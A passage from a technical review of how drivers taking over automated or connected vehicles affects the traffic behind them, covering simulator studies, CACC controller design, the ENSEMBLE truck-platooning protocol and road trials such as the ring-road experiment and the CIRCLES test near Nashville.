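Zhao, Molnar and Yu (2024), in *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety*, designed similar filters for two connected automated cars with human-driven cars between them. They treat whatever their driver model misses as an added disturbance. Some of their filters also protect the human-driven cars, which is harder because the automated car can influence those drivers only through its own motion and must anticipate their responses.

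If the human-driven cars have no radio link to the automated pair, the main controller in that design falls back to simple ACC. A fallback is useful when the usual data or estimates are no longer reliable, but it can also disturb traffic. A car that switches from CACC with a 0.6 s time gap to ACC with a 1.1 s time gap needs another 15 m of space at 30 m/s, almost as much as the overriding driver in the earlier example. The car may then also amplify the next slowdown.

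### Drivers used to automated cars

The driver behind may respond to how the car ahead moves or to a belief that it is automated. When a person takes over the car ahead, its motion can change at once, but its roof sensors are still there, so the driver behind may still believe it is automated.

In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) used a simulator with 47 drivers to separate the effect of a car's appearance from the effect of its driving style. Each person drove four times, with cars that looked either automated or ordinary and drove in either an automated or a human style. A car that looks automated but drives like a person represents an automated car in manual mode. This experiment is therefore the closest of these to an override, although the mode stayed the same throughout each drive.

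Drivers encountered the two driving styles earlier on the route. Reddy and colleagues measured car-following on the final stretch, where only the lead car's appearance differed. The lead car's speed varied between 30 and 70 km/h, with one hard stop. The experiment therefore tests expectations that drivers had already formed, which an override would upset.

Drivers stopped about 1.5 m closer to a leader that looked automated. The fitted median time gap was shorter than in the all-human condition by 0.45 s when the car also drove in the automated style and by 0.18 s in the manual-mode condition, but neither difference was statistically significant. Reddy and colleagues fitted five settings in each of two models and did not correct for the number of comparisons in these regressions, so even the standstill result is modest evidence.

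In Soni, Reddy and colleagues' *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), 18 men drove their own cars behind a Toyota Prius on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional always drove the Prius manually, but it sometimes carried a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker. The disguise made no significant difference to following distance, with half the men leaving more room behind the disguised car and half leaving less. But they were willing to pull out into smaller gaps in front of it, and they cut in closer after overtaking. People can evidently keep treating a car as automated while a person is driving it, though this driver was deliberately steady and never braked as someone might after an override.

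In Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (2020), ten drivers followed an automated car at up to 60 km/h. When they could tell it was automated, some followed more closely than usual, some left more room and some didn't change. Their behaviour didn't differ significantly from usual when they couldn't tell.

Reddy and colleagues also summarise two studies with clearer differences. De Zwart and colleagues (2023) varied the share of automated cars in simulated traffic, and Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) analysed recordings from Waymo's cars on public roads.

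| Study | Could drivers recognise the automation? | Following distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, simulator | In two of the four drives | Closer at a standstill; time gap not significantly different |
| Soni and colleagues, road | Yes, but a person was driving | No significant difference |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues, field test | In one of two settings | Varied by driver; no difference when unrecognisable |
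| De Zwart and colleagues, simulator | No | 2.09 s with no automated cars, 1.35 s with only automated cars |
| Wen, Cui and Jian, road recordings | Not measured | 2.23 s behind Waymo's cars, 2.38 s behind human drivers |

The automated cars in De Zwart's study kept shorter gaps than the simulated human drivers. The participants could not have been responding to a label, so they may have copied the traffic around them. This habit could continue after a single override.

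If two cars at the same speed brake equally hard to a stop, the follower avoids a collision only if its driver reacts within the time gap. A gap 0.15 s shorter, as behind Waymo's cars, still leaves an attentive driver plenty of time. A gap of 1.35 s is still longer than the 0.4 to 1.0 s reaction times that Li and Orosz give, but it leaves little margin for a driver who looks away or brakes less hard than the car ahead.

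### Smoother driving, and what drivers were following

Reports conflict on whether people's speed varies more or less when they follow an automated car. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) says that a 2019 field experiment by Rahmati and colleagues found more variation, while Soni and colleagues list the same experiment as showing smoother driving. A later analysis of the experiment's data by Mahdinia and colleagues supports the finding of smoother driving. According to Reddy and colleagues, it found 18.8% lower volatility in speed and 23.5% lower volatility in acceleration. *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions* also found that drivers behaved more predictably behind automated cars.

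The drivers in Mahdinia's analysis couldn't recognise the automated car, so they probably drove more smoothly because the car ahead did. That benefit would disappear as soon as a person took over and drove less evenly. On public roads, Wen, Cui and Jian found more speed variation behind Waymo's cars at low speeds and less at high speeds.

Some apparent changes in drivers' habits come from a change in which vehicles they follow. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive a simulated motorway in a virtual-reality headset. As the share of automated trucks in the surrounding traffic rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time people spent at gaps under 1.5 s fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This was because they spent more of their following time behind trucks (48%, up from 8%), and they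 left more room behind trucks throughout. They didn't become more cautious behind either kind of vehicle. The experiment can't show whether they were responding to the trucks' size or to their automation.

This suggests that drivers can adjust quickly to the vehicle in front, at least when the difference is as obvious as a truck, but an override is much less visible.

### A test with the change in mid-drive

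A direct test would put a follower behind an automated leader for long enough to form expectations, then have the leader's driver take over without warning. The leader should replay a recorded override so that every follower responds to the same motion.

The main difficulty is separating the effect of the change of driver from the effect of the dip in speed that comes with it. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for learned driving programs, pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same place. A car-following test could similarly pair a run in which the automation produces the dip and keeps driving with one in which a person takes over, produces the same dip and stays in control. Any difference in how followers behave after the dip would come from the change of driver. Comparing these followers with others that had only followed manually driven cars would show whether getting used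 to automation had made the dip itself harder to handle.

Researchers could put fixed and adaptive controllers through the same runs, mainly measuring the smallest gap, the hardest braking and the growth in speed changes. For human followers, they should also vary whether a visible sign of automation turns off at the override. *Evaluation of the human interaction with automated vehicles on highways* already exposed simulator drivers to hard braking behind both automated and manually driven cars, so a similar set-up would mainly need to add the change from automated to manual driving.

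An override can surprise each driver only once, so researchers have to study first reactions by comparing different groups of drivers. Because people differ so much in how they follow the car ahead, this takes far more drivers than having each person drive under every condition, as researchers normally would. Chen and colleagues calculated that they needed 116 drivers to detect a medium-sized difference between their four road layouts, but they had 63.

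## How can connected vehicles coordinate when one driver takes over?

If a car has a radio, it can send its acceleration to the cars behind it, along with a message that a person is now driving or that it is about to leave the platoon. The followers then don't have to infer an override from the car's motion. The acceleration is more urgent because most overrides begin with a pedal or the steering wheel and leave little time to send a message first.

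### What the acceleration signal adds

Chen and Park set out a common way for CACC to use the leader's acceleration in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control With Unconnected Vehicle in the Loop* (2022). Let e be the error in the gap, meaning the actual gap minus the one the controller wants, and e′ its rate of change. The follower's commanded acceleration is

c = kp e + kd e′ + f

The first two terms correct errors that already exist. The last term, f, is the leader's acceleration, smoothed over a period equal to the time gap T. If the signal is exact and the car obeys at once, no gap error arises, and the ratio of the follower's speed change to the leader's is

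V/U = 1 / (1 + T s)

This is the simple lag mentioned earlier, so the follower never amplifies the leader's swings, however short the time gap. Without f, the same controller is string stable only if T is at least the square root of 2/kp. With kp = 0.3, the minimum T is 2.6 s, the figure Chen and Park give for ACC.

Real signals arrive with a delay. This table uses the same model with kp = 0.3 and kd = 0.7. The model assumes the follower's engine and brakes respond instantly, so a real car with this controller would need longer gaps.

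| Leader's acceleration | Shortest string-stable time gap |
|---|---|
| Exact and immediate | no minimum |
| Received by radio, 0.1 s late | 0.5 s |
| Estimated from radar, with a 0.5 s lag | 1.0 s |
| Estimated from radar, with a 1 s lag | 1.3 s |
| Not used (ACC) | 2.6 s |

Better controllers can partly compensate for delay. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments with real vehicles have reached 0.7 s with simple controllers, 0.3 s with mixed vehicle types and about 0.25 s with identical vehicles.

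The signal is just as useful when a person is braking. If the overriding car slows by 10 m/s and its follower copies the motion 0.1 s later, the gap shrinks by 1 m. With a delay of 1.2 s, which is typical for the production ACC in the Hungarian test, the gap shrinks by 12 m.

Some CACC systems send followers the acceleration the controller has commanded, which gives them earlier notice than the measured acceleration because a car takes time to respond. After an override, the controller's command no longer controls the car's acceleration. The car then has to send its measured acceleration, or the acceleration the driver is requesting through the pedals, so that its followers don't prepare for a manoeuvre it won't make.

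### When the signal stops

A manually driven car can keep broadcasting its motion to CACC cars behind it, as Chen, Park and Hu (2022) point out in *Design and Evaluation of a Human-in-the-Loop Connected Cruise Control*, so an override needn't break the link. But radios sometimes fail, and a CACC car that suddenly falls back to ACC is then following much too closely for string stability.

Ploeg and colleagues proposed a less drastic fallback, called graceful degradation, in which the follower uses its radar to estimate the acceleration of the car ahead when it no longer receives that data. Chen and Park report that this keeps the string of cars stable at less than half the gap ACC needs, which agrees with the table. At 30 m/s, a car that had been following at 0.5 s would need to add 15 m to its gap if its estimate lagged by 0.5 s, or 63 m if it had no estimate.

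The drawback is a rougher ride, because radar measures distance and relative speed but not acceleration, which the car must calculate from noisy speed readings. If each reading has a typical error of 0.1 m/s and the car takes ten readings a second, the acceleration calculated from two successive readings has a typical error of 1.4 m/s², as large as moderate braking. Averaging over more readings reduces the noise but adds lag, which lengthens the gap, as the table shows.

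A car can also have several fallbacks. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* describes ranking the operating modes and always using the best one still available. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018), each follower normally receives data from two vehicles ahead. If one sender fails, the follower uses the other. It switches to adaptive cruise control (ACC) only when both fail.

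### Overrides at the front, middle and back

The most detailed public procedures come from ENSEMBLE, an EU-funded project that developed a common platooning system for seven brands of truck. A truck leaves the platoon when its driver presses a button, brakes or steers out, or when the connection fails.

In the system the project tested, every driver remains responsible for driving. *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2022) explains that the project first planned time gaps of 0.8 s. A safety analysis put the combination of such a short gap and a responsible driver in the strictest class of automotive safety requirements, so the project raised the minimum gap to between 1.4 and 1.6 s, depending on the maker. Vehicles must therefore follow much less closely than radio allows, so that a driver has time to take over.

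Which gaps have to open depends on where the truck is.

| Driver who takes over | Messages that remain useful | Gaps that open if the truck leaves |
|---|---|---|
| First | The truck's own speed and acceleration, for all the trucks behind | One, behind it |
| Middle | The truck's own, for those behind; those from trucks ahead, as early warning | One ahead and one behind |
| Last | Those from trucks ahead, while its gap opens | One, ahead of it |

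At 80 km/h, a 1.5 s gap is 33 m. Some European countries require 50 m between trucks outside a platoon, so leaving one means opening another 17 m. When a middle truck leaves, every truck behind it ends up about 33 m further back than it would have been. When the last truck leaves, the rest of the platoon is unaffected, but ordinary traffic behind that truck still has to react to its change of speed.

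If the first driver takes over and stays in lane, the vehicles behind don't, in principle, have to open a gap, because they can respond to a person's braking as they would to a controller's. Hard braking is an exception because the project's system doesn't brake harder than 3.5 m/s². If the first driver brakes at 5 m/s², the drivers behind have to brake manually too.

In some designs, every follower receives data directly from the first vehicle. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) puts the limit for such a string at 15 to 25 vehicles, based on a radio range of at least 300 m. If a driver in the middle takes over, the first vehicle's data becomes less useful to the vehicles behind that driver, because they can no longer reliably use it to predict what the manually driven vehicle will do.

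### From the brake pedal to rejoining

*Platooning protocol definition and communication strategy* (Atanassow, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2022) specifies the project's messages and their timing. Every truck in the platoon sends a control message 20 times a second and uses these messages to signal when it is about to leave.

A truck can detect a foot on the brake almost at once and send its next message within 50 ms. But the 0.08 s of notice typical in Wang and Zhou's recordings leaves time for only one or two messages, and the braking may already have begun. The acceleration data in those messages then helps the truck behind more than the announcement of the takeover does.

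The trucks then lengthen the gaps. A truck separating from the one ahead sets a flag to show that it is preparing to split. It can take up to 10 s to drop back, and then reports for 150 ms that it is ready. To open a gap behind itself, a truck sends a request to the truck behind, which acknowledges it, drops back and reports when it has reached a safe distance. If a departing truck that is about to be on its own gets no such reply, it stops sending control messages after 10 s.

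This sequence works well when a driver plans to leave at the next exit, because the truck behind has time to drop back gently. If the driver brakes suddenly, the gap shrinks before the truck behind has had time to widen it, so the protocol can only restore a safe distance afterward.

The first truck behind the split becomes the new leader of the trucks behind it, without a vote. It creates a new platoon identity and encryption key, which each truck passes to the next. If no trucks are following it, it continues alone.

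To rejoin, a truck follows the same procedure as a newcomer. It receives a broadcast that a truck ahead accepts followers, and compares the reported position and length with its own sensor data to confirm that the sender is directly in front. It then sends a request. If no reply arrives within 500 ms, it tries again, up to a limit of five. If it reaches the limit or is refused, it ignores the truck ahead until that truck's temporary identifier changes. A whole platoon can join another the same way, so if a middle truck changes lanes, the trucks behind it can reconnect with those in front.

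### Lost and false messages

A truck also starts a split if it receives nothing from a neighbour for 150 ms, or about three messages in a row. At 80 km/h, it travels 3.3 m in that time. The short limit keeps a truck from following a silent one for long, but it can also split a platoon unnecessarily. If each message independently had a 10% chance of being lost, three in a row would be lost about once every 55 s; with a 1% chance, about once every 14 hours. These figures are not forecasts, because real losses tend to cluster, for example when something blocks the signal. ENSEMBLE's *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (2022) revisited the timeout and fail-safe operation after tests with all seven brands.

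False messages are harder to deal with. The trucks sign and encrypt their messages, and the leader replaces the shared key about once a minute. This keeps outsiders from posing as members, but a member with a faulty sensor or compromised software can still send a false message with a valid signature. If that member falsely reports hard braking, the truck behind may brake unnecessarily and create a disturbance.

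The follower can use radar to partly check the leader's radio report. A leader braking at 3 m/s² loses 0.9 m/s in 0.3 s, well above a typical radar error of 0.1 m/s, so the follower can soon tell whether the report is true. Massow and colleagues argue similarly for receiving data only from the vehicle directly ahead, which the follower can detect itself. But waiting for confirmation loses some of the early warning that makes the radio useful.

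### What the standards define

No single standard covers the whole sequence.

| Step | Where it is defined |
|---|---|
| Performance and testing of a car with CACC | ISO 20035 |
| Regular broadcasts of position, speed and heading | Cooperative awareness message, from the European standards body ETSI |
| Warning of a hazard | ETSI's environmental notification message |
| Sharing a planned path | Manoeuvre coordination message, still in development |
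| Leaving, splitting, choosing a leader and rejoining | The ENSEMBLE specification |

ISO 20035 does not cover coordinated platoons, and the last row is a project specification rather than a standard. ERTICO's *The ENSEMBLE project platooning and contribution to fit for 55* describes an ETSI technical report as the next step towards standardising it. The specification's flags indicate that a truck is splitting from its neighbour, not that its driver has taken over, and a driver may take over for five seconds without wanting to leave the platoon.

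Few vehicles could use such a signal today. Boban, Bazzi and colleagues (2026), in *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility*, find only limited deployments of vehicle radio. They argue that awareness messages are effective only when most vehicles send them. Collective perception messages need fewer equipped vehicles, because each sender also reports the other road users its sensors detect. If the driver of an unconnected car overrides its ACC and brakes, a connected car behind it could warn vehicles further back by sending them that car's speed.

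### Looking past a car without a radio

Ordinary CACC needs data from the car directly ahead. If 20% of vehicles have a radio and they are mixed at random, a CACC car must fall back to ACC 80% of the time. But in 16% of all cases, the car directly ahead has no radio and the one in front of it does.

Chen and Park designed a controller for a connected vehicle that is following a human driver. It takes the acceleration of the connected vehicle two places ahead and uses a built-in driver model to predict what the car in between will do. Chen and Park chose one set of values that works for a wide range of drivers, rather than have the controller learn each driver's habits, which could take tens of seconds and might change in the meantime. In their calculations, a follower with a 1.2 s gap was string stable behind 99.7% of the drivers they modelled, if its own responses and the radio had no delay.

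They then simulated a car following vehicles recorded on a busy US motorway, using five recordings for each arrangement. They counted overshoots, moments when the follower's speed peaked higher or dipped lower than the lead car's.

| Unconnected cars in between | Time gap | Fewer overshoots than ACC | Smaller peak gap error than ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 s | 100% | 49% |
| 2 | 1.3 s | 83% | 38% |
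| 3 | 1.5 s | 60% | 35% |

The ACC in this comparison used the same short gaps, far below the 2.6 s it needs for string stability. The results therefore show how much the extra data helps at short gaps, but not how the design compares with an ACC at a gap long enough for it to be string stable.

Radio data from a connected vehicle beyond the car ahead helps when a disturbance starts farther up the road and the driver in between has yet to react. In an override, the disturbance starts with the driver in between, who may brake while the connected vehicle beyond is cruising steadily or even accelerating. The follower then has to rely on its radar, and the radio data may briefly cause it to respond the wrong way. Once the person has settled into driving, the radio data becomes useful again for later disturbances.

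Connected cruise control is a broader family of controllers that use data from vehicles further away. *Connected Cruise and Traffic Control for Pairs of Connected Automated Vehicles* (Guo, Orosz and Molnar, 2023) links two automated cars that have human-driven cars between them. The rear car responds to the front car's speed, and the front car responds to the rear car's, so they can smooth the traffic between them.

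A simulation of 100 vehicles tested 20 random arrangements for each share of automated cars. Any two automated cars with one to seven human-driven cars between them could pair up by radio. With pairing, the last vehicle's speed changed less than the first one's, on average, once 10% of vehicles were automated. Without radio links, about 30% had to be automated to get the same result.

Guo and colleagues call this a worst case because every human driver in the model amplifies disturbances. But the peak gain is only about 1.03 per driver, compared with 1.35 in the ring-road model described earlier. Over eight drivers, a swing would grow by a factor of 1.3 at a gain of 1.03 and by a factor of 11 at a gain of 1.35, so a pair of cars would have to correct much larger swings behind less steady drivers. Guo and colleagues tuned the controller to avoid collisions in their simulations but left a formal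 guarantee of safe distances to later work.

An override weakens the coordination between two paired cars but may not end it. If the front driver takes over and the car keeps sending its speed, the rear car can keep responding, but the front car no longer adjusts to the rear one. With only ten automated cars among 100 vehicles, losing half of one pair's cooperation could let disturbances grow again as they travel through the traffic.

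The car could also keep helping the driver after a takeover. The system designed by Chen and colleagues uses data from the car ahead to add acceleration or braking to the driver's own. In a driving simulator, it reduced time spent in unsafe situations by 81% and variation in the time gap by 31%, compared with unaided driving. The driver chooses whether to switch it on, which matters after an override because someone who has just rejected the automation may not want it working the pedals. Chen and colleagues also assume that drivers largely stop correcting speed differences themselves while the system does it. If the link then fails, drivers have to resume doing so at short notice.

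### Spreading takeovers along the road

Roadside equipment can help when many cars have to hand over control to their drivers near the same place, such as at roadworks the automation can't handle. TransAID, an EU research project coordinated by the German Aerospace Center, proposed that the infrastructure send cars takeover requests at different times and places.

Spacing out takeover requests can reduce how much the following traffic slows. Suppose ten automated cars travel at 30 m/s, 2 s apart, and after taking over, each driver widens the gap ahead by 17 m over 10 s. If every car issues its request at the same point on the road, about five drivers are widening gaps at any moment. Each averages 1.7 m/s less than the car ahead, so the fifth travels about 8.5 m/s slower than the traffic in front. If the requests come 10 s apart, only one driver is widening a gap at a time, and the average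 drop is 1.7 m/s.

Spreading out the takeovers doesn't reduce the total distance the cars lose, and it means less automated driving. When the requests run from front to back, the first driver has to take over 72 s, or 2.2 km, earlier than otherwise necessary.

Alms and Wagner found that spreading out takeover requests recovered part of the lost capacity, which supports the general idea of coordinating takeovers. Overrides can't be scheduled this way, because nobody knows in advance when a driver will brake, but the system could avoid adding planned takeovers just behind an override. A road operator could also have platoons widen their gaps before a difficult stretch. Atanassow and colleagues describe an existing roadside message that can set a minimum distance between vehicles, for instance on a bridge that can't carry several heavy trucks close together.

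### Showing drivers what the platoon is doing

Some overrides may happen because drivers can't tell whether the system is still working. *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) tests a display that shows whether the car is connected to the one ahead and how many metres separate them. An alarm sounds if the gap becomes too short.

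Fifty people used a simulator on a moving platform. Their car followed an automated leader at 80 km/h with a 10 m gap until the leader braked at 2, 4 or 6 m/s². The connection ended at that moment, so the participants had to brake themselves. Each person experienced all three braking levels with and without the display, and could take over at any time.

| | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
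| Average interventions per drive before the leader braked | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Drives that ended in a collision | 56 of 145 (39%) | 32 of 148 (22%) |

After adjusting for other factors, Hager and colleagues found that people intervened 80% more often without the display. That difference was clear, but the difference in collisions was not statistically significant. The order of the drives also affected collisions and was confounded with whether the display was on, so the display may not have caused the extra crashes. Still, the collision figures are too high to dismiss. People who intervened before the leader braked may have opened a larger gap, which would have protected them when the connection ended.

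At 80 km/h, a vehicle covers a 10 m gap in only 0.45 s, less than many people's reaction time. The display had no significant effect on how quickly people braked, but that analysis included only drives with a time headway of at least 2 s when the leader braked. It therefore left out anyone still following at the platoon's normal distance, who had the least time to react.

Hager and colleagues suggest that fewer interventions would make a platoon more string stable, but their simulation had no cars behind the participant, so it didn't measure this. It also cut the connection whenever the leader braked, which is when a working platoon would rely on it most. A display that persuades drivers to stay in automation at 0.45 s is useful only if the connection keeps working through hard braking or the car can brake safely without it.

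## What have road trials with drivers at the wheel shown?

Most road trials with a driver at the wheel tested whether a few controlled cars could smooth traffic. None of the trials described here was designed to measure how an override affects the cars behind, but drivers did take over during them, and some trials recorded every following car. On a test track, traffic waves returned after a person resumed control of the car that had been damping them. The evidence from public motorways is weaker.

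### One controlled car on a ring

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 m long. They told the drivers to behave as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared after 55 to 161 s, although the track had no junctions, hills or other bottlenecks. The waves shrank after one car began to drive differently.

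A trained driver steered that car in all three runs, but sometimes a program controlled its speed and sometimes the driver did.

| Run | Who controlled the speed after waves formed | Speed variation | Fuel use | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A program, then the driver | −81% | −43% | +14% |
| B | The driver holding a steady speed, then driving normally | −50% | −22% | +10% |
| C | A different program, until the end | −55% | −28% | −3% |

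The percentages compare traffic when waves first formed with traffic in the best period of control, so they show each method's best result. Speed variation here is the standard deviation of speed across all cars.

The program in run A held a set speed unless the car ahead was too close. It began to slow the car when the gap fell below 6 m if both cars were moving at the same speed, or below 15 m if the car was closing at 3 m/s. The program in run C did not need to be given a speed, because it used the car's own average speed over the previous 38 s, about one lap.

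In run A, the driver took back control of the speed 463 s after the start, and a wave returned. Excessive braking rose from 0.31 to 2.95 events per vehicle-kilometre. In run B, it rose from 2.27 to 9.43 when the driver stopped holding a steady speed and went back to closing gaps.

Run B showed that a person can damp waves too, since no program controlled the car's speed. An override therefore won't necessarily bring waves back if the driver leaves some room and keeps a steady speed. Waves can also return with the program still on, as they did in run A when the researchers raised the set speed from 7.5 to 8.0 m/s and the car went faster than the traffic could.

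These runs come close to testing an override, because a camera recorded all the followers before and after the change. But each change happened only once, at a planned moment. Traffic on the ring was also unstable without a driver or program to steady it, so waves would probably have returned however gently the driver took over. The runs therefore show the effect of losing a car that damps waves, but provide little evidence about abrupt takeovers.

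### Four controlled cars among eleven

CIRCLES, a research consortium led by American universities, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. McQuade, Denaro and colleagues (2022), in *Medium-scale to large-scale implementation of cyber-physical human experiments in live traffic*, describe a rehearsal there in August 2021. Eleven cars entered the motorway in a fixed order while police held back other traffic to keep the group together. The third, fifth, seventh and ninth cars had controllers trained by reinforcement learning to save fuel while avoiding large gaps and strong acceleration. People drove the other seven manually.

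The drivers of the four controlled cars were doctoral students who had worked on the system. A passenger in each car warned the others of hazards by radio. After reaching their lane, drivers switched the controller on when they saw fit, and they had instructions to switch it off if conditions became unsafe. McQuade and colleagues plot two of the controlled cars during one drive. The controllers were on for most of the drive, and each driver disengaged "a handful of times". This is too little data to calculate a disengagement rate, and the plots don't show why the drivers disengaged.

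The controllers aimed for a time gap of 2.7 to 3.0 s, while the gaps of the manually driven cars varied widely and were usually shorter. A driver who overrides such a controller may therefore move closer to the car ahead instead of dropping back. At 10 m/s, a 3 s gap is 30 m, but a driver who prefers 1.5 s plus a standstill distance of 7 m, as in the earlier examples, wants only 22 m. The driver speeds up briefly to close the gap by 8 m, which at first gives the car behind more room. The overriding driver then has 8 m less in which to absorb the next slowdown, and is more likely to pass it on to the car behind.

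The rehearsal was meant to test the equipment and logistics and to measure how the controllers affected live traffic. Its layout also suits a study of overrides well, because a manually driven car with its own recorder started directly behind each controlled one. The recorders logged speed, acceleration, the gap ahead and whether the controller was on.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

The full trial ran 100 cars in the morning rush hour in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central computer, the speed planner, estimated traffic conditions along the road and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network. It combined reports the cars sent every second with data from the traffic company INRIX that were about three minutes old.

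A controller on each car then combined the target speed with what the car's own sensors detected. On the Toyotas, it commanded the acceleration directly. On the Nissans, which were almost all of the cars, it imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons to change the set speed and following gap. The Nissans' own ACC still did the car-following, so the trial mainly tested a new way of choosing ACC settings.

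A driver steered each car and could take over at any time. The team hired more than 150 drivers, including students, security guards, delivery drivers and relatives of team members. Ameli, McQuade and colleagues (2024) describe the drivers' training in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*. Drivers learned one of two looping routes, practised a lap, and learned to switch on the cruise control once they were safely in their assigned lane towards Nashville. They drove back without the controller.

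In training, the drivers learned four priorities, in order, under the acronym SNAP: safety (avoiding injury), navigation (staying on the route), ACC (using it when safe) and position (keeping to the assigned lane). On each test day, a crew member reviewed the steps for engaging the system with each driver before they set off. These drivers had been hired to use the system, so their choices may be a poor guide to how often owners would override it on their own commute.

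### How often the controllers were on

The controllers were engaged 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers becoming more comfortable with the automation and to the cars receiving traffic information more reliably. They don't say how much each contributed.

Neither figure measures how often drivers overrode the system. A controller could be off because the driver had taken over, had not yet switched it on, or could not switch it back on. One override lasting five minutes would also lower the percentage as much as ten lasting 30 s each.

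*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on one Toyota in the fleet, which ran a different controller from most of the others. This controller could disengage on its own, for instance when another car cut in closely or the vehicle ahead braked very hard. The driver then had to restore a suitable gap by hand before switching it back on.

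The driver could switch the controller on only above 20 mph (32 km/h). If it disengaged in traffic likely to stay below that speed, a researcher in the passenger seat read the controller's commands from a computer and the driver tried to follow them. In this car's records, "off" can therefore mean either ordinary driving or the driver imitating the controller.

The low engagement on 16 November matters because the controlled cars were already sparse, at an expected 1 to 3% of traffic. If the share was 2% and each lane held 40 vehicles per kilometre, a plausible figure for heavy traffic, then at 38% engagement one vehicle in 132 would have had an active controller, or one every 3.3 km in each lane. At 78% engagement, it would have been one in 64, or one every 1.6 km. If each active car smooths traffic for only a few hundred metres behind it, a single override can remove the only damping on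 a long stretch of lane.

### What one car did to speeds behind it

Hayat and colleagues measured how far that calming reached. Their Toyota drove in the third of four lanes on 16 November, and cameras along the road recorded the vehicles around it. The Toyota's controller calculated three accelerations at every moment and used the lowest. One would keep the car able to stop if the vehicle ahead braked to a halt, another would bring it to its target speed, and the third was based on a prediction of what the vehicle ahead would do next.

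In the wave they analysed, the variance of speed fell by 52%, from 19.6 m²/s² for vehicles up to 1,400 m in front of the Toyota to 9.4 m²/s² for those up to 400 m behind it. The table shows how the result depends on the distance.

| Vehicles behind, up to | Compared with 1,400 m in front | Compared with the same distance in front |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −74% |
| 400 m | −52% | −66% |
| 600 m | −52% | −62% |
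| 800 m | −41% | −46% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −23% |
| 1,200 m | −11% | −10% |
| 1,400 m | +5% | +5% |

The smoothing was strong for about 600 m behind the car. Over the full 1,400 m behind, it disappears if the comparison is with vehicles up to 800 m or more in front. Compared with only the nearest 200 to 600 m in front, the variance was still 17 to 34% lower. (The paper's introduction claims a 50% reduction over 1.4 km behind the car, which its own table contradicts.)

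The 52% drop is in variance, which squares the differences in speed, while the ring-road results are in standard deviation. Measured as standard deviation, speed variation fell by 31%, from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s, compared with 81% in the best ring-road run. A 31% drop is still notable for one car on an open motorway, where other drivers can change lanes around it.

This evidence comes from a single wave, however. Hayat and colleagues also compared the Toyota's lane with the leftmost lane, where the same wave passed through undamped. That lane is reserved for cars with several occupants, according to Ameli and colleagues, so its traffic may behave differently regardless of the controller. The study measured what the controller did while it was working, but not what happened after the driver took over.

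### Did the whole fleet save fuel?

Lee and colleagues estimated fuel use for all traffic on the camera section and mapped it by time and place for both days, but they did not report the total fuel saved. The maps show that many waves remained, and Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to remove them all. Ameli and colleagues describe the evidence of an effect on traffic as preliminary.

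Lee and colleagues describe a wave on 16 November that two cars with active controllers visibly damped. The wave then grew as four cars with inactive controllers drove through it, and several active cars damped it again further along. This is the closest the trial came to observing an effect of manual driving on a wave. They also point to a patch of high fuel use at about 8:25 that morning, which coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were all off. No such group formed the next day, and the map shows no similarly large patch.

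The cars with inactive controllers could be a result of the bad traffic as well as a possible cause. If the other controllers also disengaged when the vehicle ahead braked hard, and could not restart at low speed, a severe wave would switch them off. The patch of high fuel use also overlaps an uphill stretch, where engines burn more fuel whether a person or a controller is driving. Two mornings are too few to separate the effect of higher engagement from ordinary differences in traffic.

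Larger figures for the project come mostly from simulation. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), an outside summary of the Berkeley team's work, reports fuel savings of up to 20% across all road users in the most congested simulated scenarios, with fewer than 5% of vehicles controlled. That figure depends on how the simulated human drivers behave and was not measured on Interstate 24.

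### Truck platoons

Truck drivers in a platoon may intervene much less often. In Germany's EDDI trial, which ended in 2019, two linked trucks drove 15 to 21 m apart for about 35,000 km on the A9 motorway between Munich and Nuremberg. The truck maker MAN and the logistics company DB Schenker, which ran the trial with a German university, reported that drivers had to intervene only about once every 2,000 km.

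The commuters whom Schwager and colleagues studied corrected their ACC's car-following about once every 17 km, more than 100 times the EDDI rate. But the EDDI figure covers only necessary interventions, while the commuters also stepped in because they disliked how the car was following. The truck drivers were professionals on a familiar motorway, and most of the commuting was on other roads.

EDDI examined reliability, fuel use and the drivers' experience. It used only two trucks, so it could not show how a disturbance grows along a platoon. If the second driver took over, only ordinary traffic was behind to respond. At 80 km/h, a 15 m gap is only 0.7 s, so even a rare intervention by the first driver would severely test the second truck's brakes and radio link.

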